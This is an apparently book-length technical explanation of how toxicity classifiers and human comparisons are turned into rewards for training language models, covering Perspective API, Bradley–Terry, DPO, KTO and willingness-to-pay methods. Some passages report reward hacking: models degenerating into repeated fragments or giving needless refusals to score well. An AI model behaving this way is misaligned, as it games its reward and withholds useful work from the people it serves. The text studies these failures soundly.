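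A *classifier* is a program that learns from labelled texts to predict the label of a new one. Its estimate mixes disagreement among readers with its own uncertainty. Suppose it gives 0.6 to a message containing an unfamiliar slang word. Perhaps 60% of readers would object to the word, or perhaps readers would all agree about it but the classifier was trained on too few examples to predict which way. Checking the classifier's accuracy on average doesn't distinguish these two explanations. A classifier is *calibrated* if its scores match the share of "toxic" verdicts, so that 80% of the verdicts on texts it scores at 0.8 are "toxic". Ten texts scored at 0.8 would meet this standard if each offended 8 readers out of 10, but also if eight offended everybody and two offended nobody.

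### How Jigsaw defined its score

The best-known toxicity score comes from Perspective API, a free service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017 to help websites moderate comments. At its peak it processed 500 million requests a day, according to Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) in *Bye Bye Perspective API*. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave a discussion.

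Jigsaw's old home page for Perspective API describes the score as "the likelihood that someone will perceive the text as toxic". This agrees with how Jigsaw collected its data. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI* reports that 3 to 10 people normally judged each comment, and that the purpose was to predict the probability that an individual would find it toxic. The score is therefore a classifier's estimate of the share of people who would find a comment toxic.

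Other official descriptions differ. Google's technical specification for the service calls the score a "level of confidence" in the label, while Conversation AI, the research project behind the service, describes the score as similarity to comments that people have called toxic. Researchers who used the score have also interpreted it differently. *Polarized Patterns of Language Toxicity and Sentiment of Debunking Posts* (2025) takes 0.7 to mean that 7 out of 10 people would find a comment toxic. *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2023) takes 0.6 to mean that 6 out of 10 raters did label it toxic, which cannot be right for new tweets that no rater had seen.

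Researchers also disagree about whether the score is a calibrated probability. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, call it calibrated. Hartmann and colleagues say it is not, because Jigsaw's documentation describes adjusting the scores to a dataset in which exactly half the comments are toxic. This adjustment matters if toxic comments are rare. With an even split, a score of 0.8 means the evidence favours "toxic" by 4 to 1. If only 8% of real comments are toxic, the harmless ones outnumber them by 11.5 to 1, so the odds become 4 to 11.5 and the probability is 0.26.

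This adjustment keeps the texts in order but, as with models P and Q earlier, it can reverse the order of averages. Suppose that every text by model X has a true probability of 0.26 of being toxic, while half the texts by model Y have a probability of 0.8 and the other half 0. Y is worse on average, at 0.40 compared with 0.26 for X. On the adjusted scale, 0.26 becomes 0.80 and 0.8 becomes 0.98, so X averages 0.80 and Y only 0.49. Training that minimises the average score would therefore favour Y. Converting the labels into scores can reintroduce the spacing problem, which the labels themselves did not have.

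The labels also do not quite match the published definition. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive someone away, while the instructions to raters required only one of the two.

### Why a mild insult can outscore a veiled threat

Suppose one message to the landlord says "You are an idiot" and another says "It would be a shame if something happened to your car". Nearly every reader would call the insult toxic, so the share of readers who label it toxic is close to 1. Some would take the remark about the car as a threat and others as clumsy small talk, so its share might be 0.5. The threat is worse but gets the lower share, because the share measures how many people recognise an offence. It could stand in for severity only if worse texts were always easier to recognise. Welbl and colleagues make the same point about Perspective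 API, where a text that scores 0.7 is more likely to be toxic than one that scores 0.5, but not necessarily more severe.

Classifier errors can widen the gap. In 2017 MIT Technology Review found that "Trump sucks" scored 96% for toxicity, "race war now" 24% and "The Holocaust never happened" 21%. Four out of five readers are unlikely to have found Holocaust denial acceptable, so the low score was probably a mistake by the classifier, which seems to have relied on rude words. A journalist picked these examples from an early version, so they are weak evidence of how often such errors happened.

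Jigsaw treated severity as a separate question. Its Perspective API scores severe toxicity, insults and threats separately, and Jigsaw later ran a competition to rank about 14,000 comments from innocuous to outrageous. San José State University's *Kaggle Competition Jigsaw Rate Severity of Toxic Comments* explains that the organisers checked the entries against human rankings of pairs of comments. To measure severity, Jigsaw had to ask people which of two comments was worse instead of asking a yes-or-no question about each one.

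### Turning the score into a reward

Researchers who wanted less toxic language models already had a number to minimise. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) and Cao, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Sparse Rewards*, both use this reward for a complete text:

$$r(x, y) = 1 - \text{toxicity}(y)$$

The prompt $x$ does not appear on the right-hand side, so a polite recipe for soup would earn the tenant's model the same reward as a polite letter. The omission is deliberate, because *Fine-Grained Human Feedback* treats toxicity as the only undesired behaviour in this task.

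Both papers also try to reward individual parts of the text. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback* queries the API after every sentence and rewards each sentence by how much it lowers toxicity. Apart from a constant, these rewards add up to the formula above, so the best policy stays the same, but training reached lower toxicity in fewer steps. *Beyond Sparse Rewards* uses a second language model to label the toxic passages. Training on these labels alone worked better than training on the API score alone, even though the API score was the measure of success. In both cases the gain comes from finding the offensive words faster, and the reward still doesn't measure whether the text is useful.

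If the reward in the landlord example is the share of raters who call a message non-toxic, the firm and polite message (A) and the courteous but useless one (C) both earn 1, while the insulting one (B) earns 0.4. Under the ideal policy, the ratio of A's probability to C's is their ratio under the reference model multiplied by $e^{(1-1)/\beta} = 1$. The KL penalty therefore keeps A as likely relative to C as it was under the reference model, but the reward does nothing to make the useful message more likely than the useless one.

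Suppose that the reference model writes A 20% of the time, B 20% and C 60%, and that $\beta$ is 0.1. B, the insulting message, becomes about 400 times rarer relative to A and almost disappears. A and C stay in the same proportion to each other, so the new model writes A 25% of the time and C 75%. The average of the raters' 1-to-5 scores falls slightly, from 2.76 to 2.70, because B was effective despite the insult. The average reward rises from 0.88 to nearly 1.

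Without the KL penalty, a model can get a high reward without writing sentences. Faal, Schmitt and Yu (2022), in *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models*, trained GPT-2 with a toxicity classifier as the reward, once with the penalty and once without. With the penalty, the model continued a prompt about two Asian girls with a dull but readable sentence about a film. Without it, the model repeated the fragment "cour" over and over, and it continued another prompt by repeating "with the relationship". The repeated text contains nothing toxic, so nothing in it should lower the reward.

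A model can also safely earn the full reward by refusing, since "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" is not toxic. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) reports similar behaviour in ordinary RLHF. It lists overly cautious answers among its examples of reward hacking, where a model earns a high reward in a way that the developers did not intend. The reward there came from a general reward model, so toxicity classifiers are not the only cause of such answers.

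A second reward can break the tie between A and C. *Text Detoxification* (2025) trains a model to rewrite toxic sentences. Its reward combines a classifier's probability that the new sentence is non-toxic with a measure of how close its meaning is to the original, and a number $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. This works well for rewriting because the original sentence provides a standard for the meaning. The tenant's message has no original, so somebody would have to judge its usefulness separately.

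### What happened when researchers minimised the score

Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind investigated what lowering a language model's Perspective score achieves. They tested three methods, none of them reinforcement learning, on a model with 1.4 billion parameters. They removed web pages with high scores from the training data, steered the model away from toxic text as it wrote, and had it generate up to four texts, keeping one that a separate classifier labelled harmless. The strictest filter removed every page with a score above 0.05, which left 22% of the pages.

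Toxicity fell sharply by the automatic measure. In 25 attempts per prompt, the original model wrote at least one text with a toxicity score above 0.5 for 44% of harmless prompts and 87% of toxic prompts. With all three methods, these rates fell to 1% and 8%.

The researchers then had people judge 300 texts for each setting, with at least three raters per text. They included extra texts with high scores and corrected for this in the averages. The raters agreed that the methods had reduced toxicity overall, so the score was of some use. But they disagreed with the score about the texts that still scored above 0.75, and after strong detoxification they judged most of these to be non-toxic.

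When a model produces toxic text less often, a larger share of the texts a classifier flags are harmless, even though the classifier has not changed. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of toxic texts and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If 20% of a model's texts are toxic, 96% of the flagged texts are toxic. If detoxification cuts the toxic share to 0.5%, only 31% of the flagged texts are toxic. Further training on the score would then mostly remove harmless text.

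The false alarms also tended to involve mentions of identity. Among the strictly filtered model's texts that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay". Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* traces such errors to the training data, where most comments that mentioned a race, religion or gender were labelled toxic. A classifier can then learn to treat the mention itself as a sign of toxicity. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google* found that "As a Black woman, I agree with the previous comment" scored 32%, while the same sentence with "a French man" scored 3%.

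Filtering passed these errors on to the language model. Welbl and colleagues measured this with the model's *loss*, which is higher when the model predicts a text less well. The strictest filter raised the loss to about the level of an unfiltered model a third of the size. The loss rose more for text about female actors than about male actors, and more for text about ethnic minorities than about European Americans, with the largest increase for Hispanic Americans. It also rose more for tweets in African-American English than for tweets in White-aligned English, which the original model already predicted better.

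The data filter caused this damage by removing most of the training data, so the experiment does not show how much harm reinforcement learning with the same score would do. Choosing among finished texts raised the loss only a little and about equally for all groups. But the researchers prove that loss can hardly reveal bias in this method. A filter that accepts at least a fraction $\epsilon$ of the texts can raise the loss per token on a text of $n$ tokens by at most $\ln(1/\epsilon)/n$. If a filter accepts a quarter of all texts, the maximum for a 100-token text is 0.014, so the filter could reject everything about women and barely change the loss.

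The score can also differ between groups even where human raters find no clear difference. When the researchers prompted the strictly filtered model with tweets, the API scored at least one of the resulting texts as toxic for 22% of the tweets in African-American English and 14% of those in White-aligned English. Human raters gave the texts average toxicities of 0.02 and 0.04, respectively, a difference well within the margin of error for 100 texts per group.

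### Correcting the classifier

Faal and colleagues tried to remove the bias before using a classifier as the reward. They started from about 1.8 million labelled comments published by Jigsaw. Their classifier learned six tasks at once, predicting whether a comment was toxic and in what way, and whether it mentioned a gender, religion, ethnicity or sexual orientation. The idea is that a classifier that separately records a mention of Muslims, for example, is less likely to treat that mention as a sign of toxicity.

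To get clean labels, they counted a comment as toxic if at least half of its raters had said so and as non-toxic only if none had. This gave 144,334 toxic and 1,264,764 non-toxic comments and left out nearly 400,000 in between, about 22% of the total. Message B would have counted as toxic with three votes out of five, the same as a message with five, but would have been left out with two. The classifier therefore learned from clear cases, although disagreement is common. In *Designing toxic content classification for a diversity of perspectives* (2021), 85% of comments drew some form of disagreement.

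The six-task classifier detected toxicity better than a single-task one, with an F1 score (which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms) of 0.89 instead of 0.77. Faal and colleagues then trained the smallest version of GPT-2, using the classifier's output minus a KL penalty as the reward. The share of toxic prompts that produced at least one toxic text in 20 attempts fell from 70% to 4%. For prompts about African Americans, the share fell from 45% to 1.8%, and for prompts about European Americans it fell from 37% to 1.8%, closing the gap between the two groups. The text stayed about as fluent on most topics but became noticeably less natural for prompts about religion.

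These results are promising but do not show that the bias has gone. The researchers measured success with Perspective API, and their classifier had learned from labels that Jigsaw collected, so the API and the classifier may share mistakes. They did not ask people to judge the texts. They also did not train a language model with the single-task classifier for comparison, so the improvement may come mainly from reinforcement learning rather than the extra tasks.

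### A measure that changed and then closed

Jigsaw regularly retrained Perspective API's classifier, which was sensible because slang and coded insults change, but it did so without version numbers or a full record of changes. Hartmann and colleagues report that when other researchers rescored a standard collection of prompts with a later version, the number of toxic prompts fell by 49%. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 went the other way. The ranking of 37 language models on a widely used benchmark also changed.

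When a classifier provides the reward for training, changing the classifier changes the training goal. *Reward-Augmented Decoding* (2023) compares several detoxification methods and rescores most of their texts with the newest version of the API. Two of the methods had used the API as their reward during training, so a different version would have produced a different model. Rescoring their texts was not enough, and the paper had to reuse their old results.

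Hartmann and colleagues surveyed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective API. Of these, 61 used it to measure the toxicity of language models and 29 used it to filter training data. Some did both. Researchers also used the API to supply labels for other classifiers, which they then tested against the API. A model that inherits the API's errors does well in such a test because it is judged by labels with the same errors. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback* and *Beyond Sparse Rewards* have a milder form of this problem, since a lower score shows that training lowered the score but not necessarily that the text became less toxic.

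Some of the API's faults were hard for outsiders to detect. It scored only the first 501 characters of a text, which its documentation did not mention. Used as a reward, it would not penalize insults after that point. In *Toxic Bias*, Nogara, Pierri and colleagues found that the API rated German text as more toxic than text in other languages. Researchers could measure such differences but not explain them, because Jigsaw had not documented who the raters were.

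Jigsaw will end the API after 31 December 2026 and will not help users move to another tool, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Nobody will then be able to repeat an experiment that used the API as a reward. Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million texts, which help with old comparisons but cannot be used to score new responses. They acknowledge that the API's faults are better known, and not necessarily worse, because Jigsaw published more about it than competitors did about their own tools.

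### What labels are good for

Most of these problems come from the question "Is it toxic?" and from the classifier, so a different yes-or-no question could avoid some of them. Suppose the five raters say whether they would send each message, and they say yes to anything they scored 4 or 5. Then A gets 1, B gets 0.4 and C gets 0, which breaks the tie between the best message and the useless one. But the result depends on the lowest score that counts as a yes. If the raters instead say whether each message is acceptable, and they say yes to anything they scored 3 or higher, A still gets 1, but B and C both get 0.4.

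Labels are also quick to collect, since a rater has to read only one text before answering, and many products already gather them through thumbs-up buttons. With labels, a rater can also reject both of two insulting letters, whereas a rater asked which is better has to pick one.

Some rules really are yes-or-no rules. A message either reveals the landlord's home address or does not, and a finer scale would add little. For a rule like this, the average label is exactly what a developer wants to know, namely how often the model breaks it. (The developer may still prefer to set a limit on that rate instead of subtracting it from the reward.)

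Developers can train a language model on labels without a separate reward model. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues introduced a method for this in 2024, called Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO) after two psychologists who studied how people judge gains and losses. KTO needs only a collection of responses with the labels "desirable" and "undesirable", and the two kinds do not have to answer the same prompts. For each response it calculates the same logarithm as the KL penalty, $r = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$. It then compares $r$ with $z_0$, an estimate of the KL divergence, and assigns the response a value:

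$$v = \begin{cases} \lambda_D \, \sigma(\beta (r - z_0)) & \text{if the response is desirable} \\ \lambda_U \, \sigma(\beta (z_0 - r)) & \text{if it is undesirable} \end{cases}$$

Here $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, $\beta$ sets how quickly it levels off, and $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ are weights, which help when one label is much more common. Training makes the average value as large as possible, so desirable responses become more likely and undesirable ones less likely. Because $\sigma$ levels off, a response far from $z_0$ in either direction has little further influence. This makes the method more tolerant of wrong labels, but it may also ignore difficult examples that are correctly labelled. In experiments with models of 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO did as well as or better than methods that learn from pairs of responses.

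This is good evidence that labels contain enough information to train a capable model. The result depends on the label covering the whole response, because "non-toxic" can't take usefulness into account the way "desirable" can. KTO also cannot distinguish a desirable letter from a much better one unless the data contain many labels for similar letters.

Newer classifiers let developers change the question. Llama Guard from Meta and ShieldGemma from Google are language models that read a written policy together with the text and judge whether the text violates it. A policy for the tenant's letters could forbid insults and threats of violence but allow a warning about legal action. A "yes" then means that the letter violates the policy, which is clearer than an estimate of how many unknown readers would object. Hartmann and colleagues consider this an improvement, but note that whoever writes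 the policy now defines toxicity, and that developers track versions of their policy prompts no more carefully than Jigsaw tracked its models. A developer who uses such a label as a reward needs to keep both the exact policy wording and the exact classifier, because changing either changes what the model learns.

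## Choosing the better of two responses

Most reward models learn from comparisons between two responses to the same prompt. Lambert reports that developers who also collect scores often keep them only as supplementary information. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) gives the usual reason for preferring comparisons, which is that people can reliably say which of two paragraphs is better but cannot attach a meaningful number to a paragraph.

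Comparisons do not require raters to share a scale. In the landlord example, Rater 3 scored messages A, B and C at 4, 2 and 3, Rater 4 at 5, 2 and 3, and Rater 5 at 4, 1 and 2. Their scores differ, but all three prefer A to C and C to B, so they would choose the same message in every comparison. A strict rater and a generous one can therefore work on the same dataset without anyone correcting for the difference.

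Raters can also rank several responses at once, which yields many comparisons for little extra reading. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI's raters ranked between 4 and 9 responses per prompt, and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs. These pairs overlap heavily, and Lambert explains that a reward model overfits to particular prompts if developers scatter them through the dataset. OpenAI therefore kept all the pairs from one prompt together and averaged their effect.

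### From choices to rewards

Raters disagree with each other, and the same rater may choose differently on another day, so a theory of comparisons has to predict probabilities. The Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, gives every response $i$ a positive strength $p_i$ and assumes that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}$$

A response with strength 3 then beats one with strength 1 three times out of four. To get rewards that can take any value, write each strength as $p_i = e^{r_i}$ and divide the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r_i}$:

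$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i} + e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i - r_j)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function as in KTO. Solving for the difference in rewards gives $r_i - r_j = \ln \frac{P}{1-P}$, the logarithm of the odds that raters choose response $i$ over response $j$.

| How often raters choose the better response | Difference in reward |
|---|---|
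| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 |
| 75% | 1.10 |
| 90% | 2.20 |
| 99% | 4.60 |

Economists call this formula the binary logit model. In their interpretation, a rater perceives the value of each response with some random error and picks the response whose value seems higher. The formula follows if the difference between the two errors has a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped.

Training looks for the rewards that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The probability of a whole set of independent choices is a product, and its logarithm is a sum, so this is the same as minimising the average of

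$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_c) - r_\phi(x, y_r)\big)$$

where $y_c$ is the response the rater chose and $y_r$ the one the rater rejected. This quantity is the loss. It is 0.69 if the two rewards are equal, 0.13 if the chosen response is ahead by 2, and 2.13 if it is behind by 2. The push on the difference is $1 - \sigma(r_\phi(x, y_c) - r_\phi(x, y_r))$, which equals 0.12 when the chosen response is ahead by 2 and 0.88 when it is behind by 2, so training works hardest on the pairs that the reward model still gets wrong.

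Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies the same loss without a separate reward model. The formula for the ideal policy under the training objective can be turned round to express the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^{*}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The quantity $Z(x)$ is hard to calculate, but it depends only on the prompt. The loss contains only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels, and developers can train the language model directly on the comparisons.

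### Fitting the three messages

The five raters' scores imply 15 comparisons. A beats B by 3 to 2, A beats C by 5 to 0, and C beats B by 3 to 2. That gives A 8 wins, B 4 and C 3. The loss is smallest when its slope with respect to each reward is zero, which happens when the predicted number of wins for every response equals the actual number:

$$W_i = \sum_{j \neq i} 5\,\sigma(r_i - r_j)$$

Here $W_i$ is the number of wins for response $i$, and the 5 is the number of raters who judged each pair. If we set the reward of C to 0, the solution is about 1.55 for A and 0.31 for B. We check these values in the table.

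| Pair | Actual result | Predicted probability | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 3 to 2 | 0.78 | 3.88 to 1.12 |
| A against C | 5 to 0 | 0.82 | 4.12 to 0.88 |
| B against C | 2 to 3 | 0.58 | 2.88 to 2.12 |

The predicted wins add up to the actual totals, with 3.88 + 4.12 = 8 for A, 1.12 + 2.88 = 4 for B and 0.88 + 2.12 = 3 for C. But the prediction for each pair is not exactly right, because no set of rewards could match all three pairs. Under the Bradley–Terry model, odds multiply along a chain. If A beats B at odds of 3 to 2 and B beats C at odds of 2 to 3, then A and C should be evenly matched, but all five raters preferred A. The fit is a compromise, and it places B above C although three of the five raters preferred C. This conflict comes from combining several people's choices.

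With the same raters and opinions, average scores rank the messages in the same order as the Bradley–Terry fit but space them differently. The averages for A, B and C were 4.2, 3.0 and 2.2, so the gap between A and B is one and a half times the gap between B and C. In the Bradley–Terry fit, the first gap is about four times the second. Suppose the reference model writes B and C equally often and $\beta$ is 0.5. The ideal policy then writes B, the insulting message, about five times as often as C, the useless one, if the rewards are average scores, but less than twice as often if they come from comparisons.

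The fit also depends on having several connected pairs. If the dataset contained only the comparisons between A and C, the loss would keep falling as the difference between them grew, so the best difference would be infinite. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) point out in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that real datasets typically contain a single comparison for each pair, so the data don't show how often raters would choose one response over the other. The reward model has to estimate this from similar pairs. The size of the differences therefore depends partly on which pairs it treats as similar and on how long training lasts. Lambert notes that developers usually train on the comparisons only once, to avoid overfitting.

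### What comparisons leave undetermined

Rewards of 101.55, 100.31 and 100 would fit the landlord comparisons exactly as well as 1.55, 0.31 and 0. For each prompt, we can add a different constant to all the rewards without changing the fit. This is harmless for training, but it means that rewards for different prompts cannot be compared.

Rawat demonstrates this with a small decision problem about whether to keep or replace an engine. At low mileage, the true reward is 1.0 for keeping the engine and −0.5 for replacing it. At high mileage, the rewards are 0.2 and −0.5. Rawat works out the ideal policy for these rewards and then recovers the rewards from the policy, as in DPO. The recovered values are 0.24 and −1.26 for low mileage, and 0.30 and −0.40 for high mileage. They preserve the difference between keeping and replacing at each mileage (1.5 and 0.7), but their levels are wrong. Keeping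 the engine appears slightly better at high mileage than at low mileage, when it is actually much worse.

A comparison also doesn't show whether either response is good. Lambert stresses that the chosen response need not be correct, only better than the alternative, and that a model can learn from pairs in which both answers are wrong. This works because training only requires a direction of improvement. But comparisons don't help a developer who wants to withhold every letter below a certain standard, because no particular reward value corresponds to that standard.

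The most serious problem is that the Bradley–Terry model infers the strength of a preference from how consistently people choose. Whitfill and Slocum compare two improvements. One corrects only an obvious spelling error, and the other replaces dangerous medical advice with accurate advice. The second could save a life, but raters would choose the improved version nearly every time in both cases. If they chose it 99% of the time, the model would value both improvements at 4.6 points.

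The opposite error occurs when people care a great deal but disagree. Three raters found message B toxic and two thought it the best of the three messages, so A is only 1.24 points ahead of B. A version of A with one typing error removed would probably beat the original by a wider margin, because nobody would object to the correction. How consistently raters choose one response is a reasonable guide to how strongly they prefer it when their choices vary mainly because they struggle to see a difference, but a poor one when the difference is obvious and trivial, or when raters want different things.

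### A proof that comparisons are not enough

Whitfill and Slocum formalise the problem of strength. They consider a person whose preferences among language models satisfy the four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern, and a dataset of that person's choices between pairs of responses to the same prompt. An algorithm receives this dataset and a list of language models that training could produce, and must return one of the models. They prove that no algorithm can return the person's favourite for every possible list and every possible set of preferences, however many comparisons the dataset contains.

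The proof uses only two models and two prompts. Suppose one prompt asks for the letter to the landlord and the other for the safe dose of a medicine. Model 1 gives the better answer about the medicine, Model 2 writes the better letter, and the models are otherwise identical. Two people, Ana and Ben, agree about which answer is better on each prompt. Ana values the improvement in the medical answer at 10 and the improvement in the letter at 1, so she wants Model 1. Ben values them at 1 and 3, so he wants Model 2. Ana and Ben make the same choice in every comparison, so they produce the same dataset. The algorithm must therefore return the same model for both, which is the wrong model for one of them. Collecting more comparisons doesn't help, because they would agree on those too.

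The theorem matters only if training forces trade-offs between prompts. Whitfill and Slocum checked this by following 100 held-out examples through a DPO run. The average loss fell, but for 27% of the examples it ended higher than it had started, and nothing in the data showed whether those examples mattered more or less than the ones that improved.

The result has two limits. First, its dataset records a fixed choice for each pair, whereas the Bradley–Terry model assumes that choices are partly random and uses their frequencies to estimate strength. If that assumption were true, the theorem would not apply, so Whitfill and Slocum argue against it separately with the spelling example. Second, the theorem covers only comparisons within a single prompt. If a developer asked Ana and Ben whether they would rather have the better letter or the better medical answer, they would give different replies.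 Ordinary comparisons don't connect one prompt with another in this way, and a developer can make that connection with a choice between two options as well as with numbers.

### Asking what an improvement is worth

The remedy that Whitfill and Slocum propose is to ask for a price. The rater picks the better response and then states the most they would be happy to pay to get it instead of the worse one. This is *willingness to pay*, a standard measure in economics. An improvement worth \$5 should count as much as five improvements worth \$1 each, and this should hold across prompts. If $w$ is the stated amount for moving from response $y$ to response $y'$, the reward model learns by minimising

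$$\big(r(x, y') - r(x, y) - w\big)^2$$

They prove that the model with the highest average reward is then always the one the person prefers, if the data cover every pair and an extra dollar is worth the same to the person however much they have already spent. For their experiments they used Cardinal Direct Preference Optimization (CDPO), a version of DPO that fits the policy directly to the stated amounts.

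Five hired raters, some undergraduates and some experienced freelancers, made more than 25,000 judgements on pairs of responses from two public collections of chatbot conversations. They reported that stating an amount took only about 6–10% longer than just choosing the better response. In a pair with a high value of 6.34, one response listed common data structures in computing and the other was a spreadsheet error message. In a pair with a low value of 0.13, both responses explained the term "nuclear family" adequately.

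The amounts did not follow the logistic distribution that the Bradley–Terry model implies. Their distribution was more sharply peaked, and very large amounts were rarer. A model trained on the amounts predicted amounts for new pairs with 56% less squared error than one trained only on the choices. The lower error shows that the amounts contain information that carries over to new pairs, but not that they measure utility, because a model trained on any consistent habit of the raters would predict that habit better than one that was not.

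The first experiment is the most direct test. Whitfill and Slocum constructed pairs of models that differ on only three prompts, so that a rater could judge the models as wholes. Raters compared the responses, stated amounts, and finally said which model they preferred. In 401 cases, CDPO favoured the preferred model 90.3% of the time and DPO 83.3%. The two methods disagreed in 48 cases, where CDPO was right 44 times and DPO 16 times. (These add up to more than 48 because either answer counted as right when the rater had no preference.)

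The difference is statistically significant and supports the theory, but it may be somewhat inflated. The researchers piloted several versions of the procedure and expanded the one with promising results. Each rater had also just put a price on the three differences, which may have encouraged them to judge the models by adding up prices. Plain comparisons also usually led to the right model (83.3% for DPO), at least when there were only three prompts.

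The second experiment used an existing reward model instead of people to judge responses, and treated its scores as the "true" rewards. DPO used only which response had the higher reward, while CDPO also used the size of the difference. A model with 7 billion parameters reached a 50% higher average reward with CDPO than with DPO, and CDPO did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO after more than 14,000. The reward differences contain no human error and come from the same function that measures success, so the result estimates how much perfect knowledge of preference strength would help. It provides little evidence about whether people can supply that knowledge.

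The third experiment trained the same model on the human data. Most of the measures below count how often the trained model ranks a new pair of responses the same way the rater did.

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Pairs weighted by the stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs weighted by importance, as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ mainly in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
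| Pairs that differ mainly in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a test of chatbot answers | 3.8% | 5.9% |

CDPO did better on the pairs that mattered more and DPO did better on style. The theory predicts this trade-off, since counting every comparison equally favours easy stylistic improvements, but it is a real drawback for a user who cares about style. However, the evidence is weak. Both methods rank pairs barely better than chance overall, and the paper gives no margins of error for this experiment. The results also depend strongly on $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.01$ instead of 0.1, CDPO led by 65% to 50% on all pairs, while with $\beta = 0.25$ both fell to 34%. The style percentages match 6 and 5 correct out of 9, so there may have been very few such pairs.

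### Whether money is a common scale

The proof for willingness to pay assumes that raters state their true amounts. Nobody actually paid, so Whitfill and Slocum rely on earlier research in which real and hypothetical amounts did not differ much. If every rater stated double the true amount, the policy would not suffer, because adjusting $\beta$ compensates for multiplying all the rewards by the same number. But since raters don't have to pay what they state, they may exaggerate for safe medical advice and not for a better letter, which would make the balance between the two prompts wrong.

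Five raters is also a small number, and on a small shared set they agreed with each other only about 67% of the time, when chance would give 50%. This casts doubt on the idea that people compare texts reliably. Such disagreement affects plain comparisons as much as prices, but a mistaken judgement with a high price does more damage than one mistaken choice among thousands of equal weight.

A dollar is also worth more to some people than to others. A student may offer \$1 for an improvement that a well-paid professional would value at \$10, even if both care about it equally. Whitfill and Slocum therefore divide each rater's amounts by how widely they vary. This removes the effect of differences in wealth, but it also removes real differences in how much people care. They justify the division on the grounds that a reward may be multiplied by any positive number, but that number must be the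 same for every prompt. Only one rater judged each pair in their training data, so dividing by a different number for each rater changes the relative weight of the prompts. The effect would roughly average out if the raters received similar mixtures of prompts, but not if one rater handled most of the medical questions.

It is also unclear whose money should count. Whitfill and Slocum interpret the preferences in their theorem as the developer's, but the amounts came from hired raters. A rater has little reason to pay for a correct answer to a stranger's question about a medicine, although the developer might consider that question the most important prompt in the dataset. For some of the data, raters instead expressed each improvement as a multiple of a reference improvement. This avoids the problem of wealth, but raters still have to judge how many better-written letters are worth one answer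 that gives a safer dose.

### Comparisons with a stated strength

A less demanding question is whether the chosen response is "slightly better", "better" or "significantly better". Many datasets contain such answers. Lambert reports that the most common practice is to discard the strength of the preference and keep only the choice, as researchers at Anthropic did in early work with an eight-point scale. Developers who want to use the strength have tried several changes to the Bradley–Terry loss, all of which require them to choose the number for each level of strength themselves.

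For Llama 2, Meta subtracted a margin from the difference in reward:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_c) - r_\phi(x, y_r) - m\big)$$

One set of margins was 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". With a margin of 3, the loss when the chosen response scores 3 points above the rejected one is the same as the loss for equal scores without a margin, so training keeps widening the gap. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because the benefit diminished as its models and data grew.

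A second device, from NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 team, multiplies the loss by 3, 2 or 1, so that a strong preference counts as much as three weak ones. A third treats each answer as a probability, for example 0.95 for the strongest preference, then 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65. By the Bradley–Terry formula, these probabilities correspond to reward differences of 2.94, 1.73, 1.10 and 0.62. The developer has therefore decided, without asking any rater, that the reward difference for "significantly better" should be nearly five times the difference for "negligibly better".

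Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, learn these distances from the data. They use ordinal regression, an established statistical method for answers that come in a fixed order. Let $s = r_\phi(x, y) - r_\phi(x, y')$ be the difference in reward between two responses, and let $z$ be the rater's answer, from −3 ("significantly worse") through 0 ("about equal") to 3 ("significantly better"). Six thresholds $\zeta_{-3} < \zeta_{-2} < \zeta_{-1} < \zeta_1 < \zeta_2 < \zeta_3$ divide the possible differences into seven ranges, one for each answer. The probability of each answer is

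$$P(z \mid s) = \begin{cases} \sigma(\zeta_{z+1} - s) - \sigma(\zeta_z - s) & \text{if } z > 0 \\ \sigma(\zeta_1 - s) - \sigma(\zeta_{-1} - s) & \text{if } z = 0 \\ \sigma(\zeta_z - s) - \sigma(\zeta_{z-1} - s) & \text{if } z < 0 \end{cases}$$

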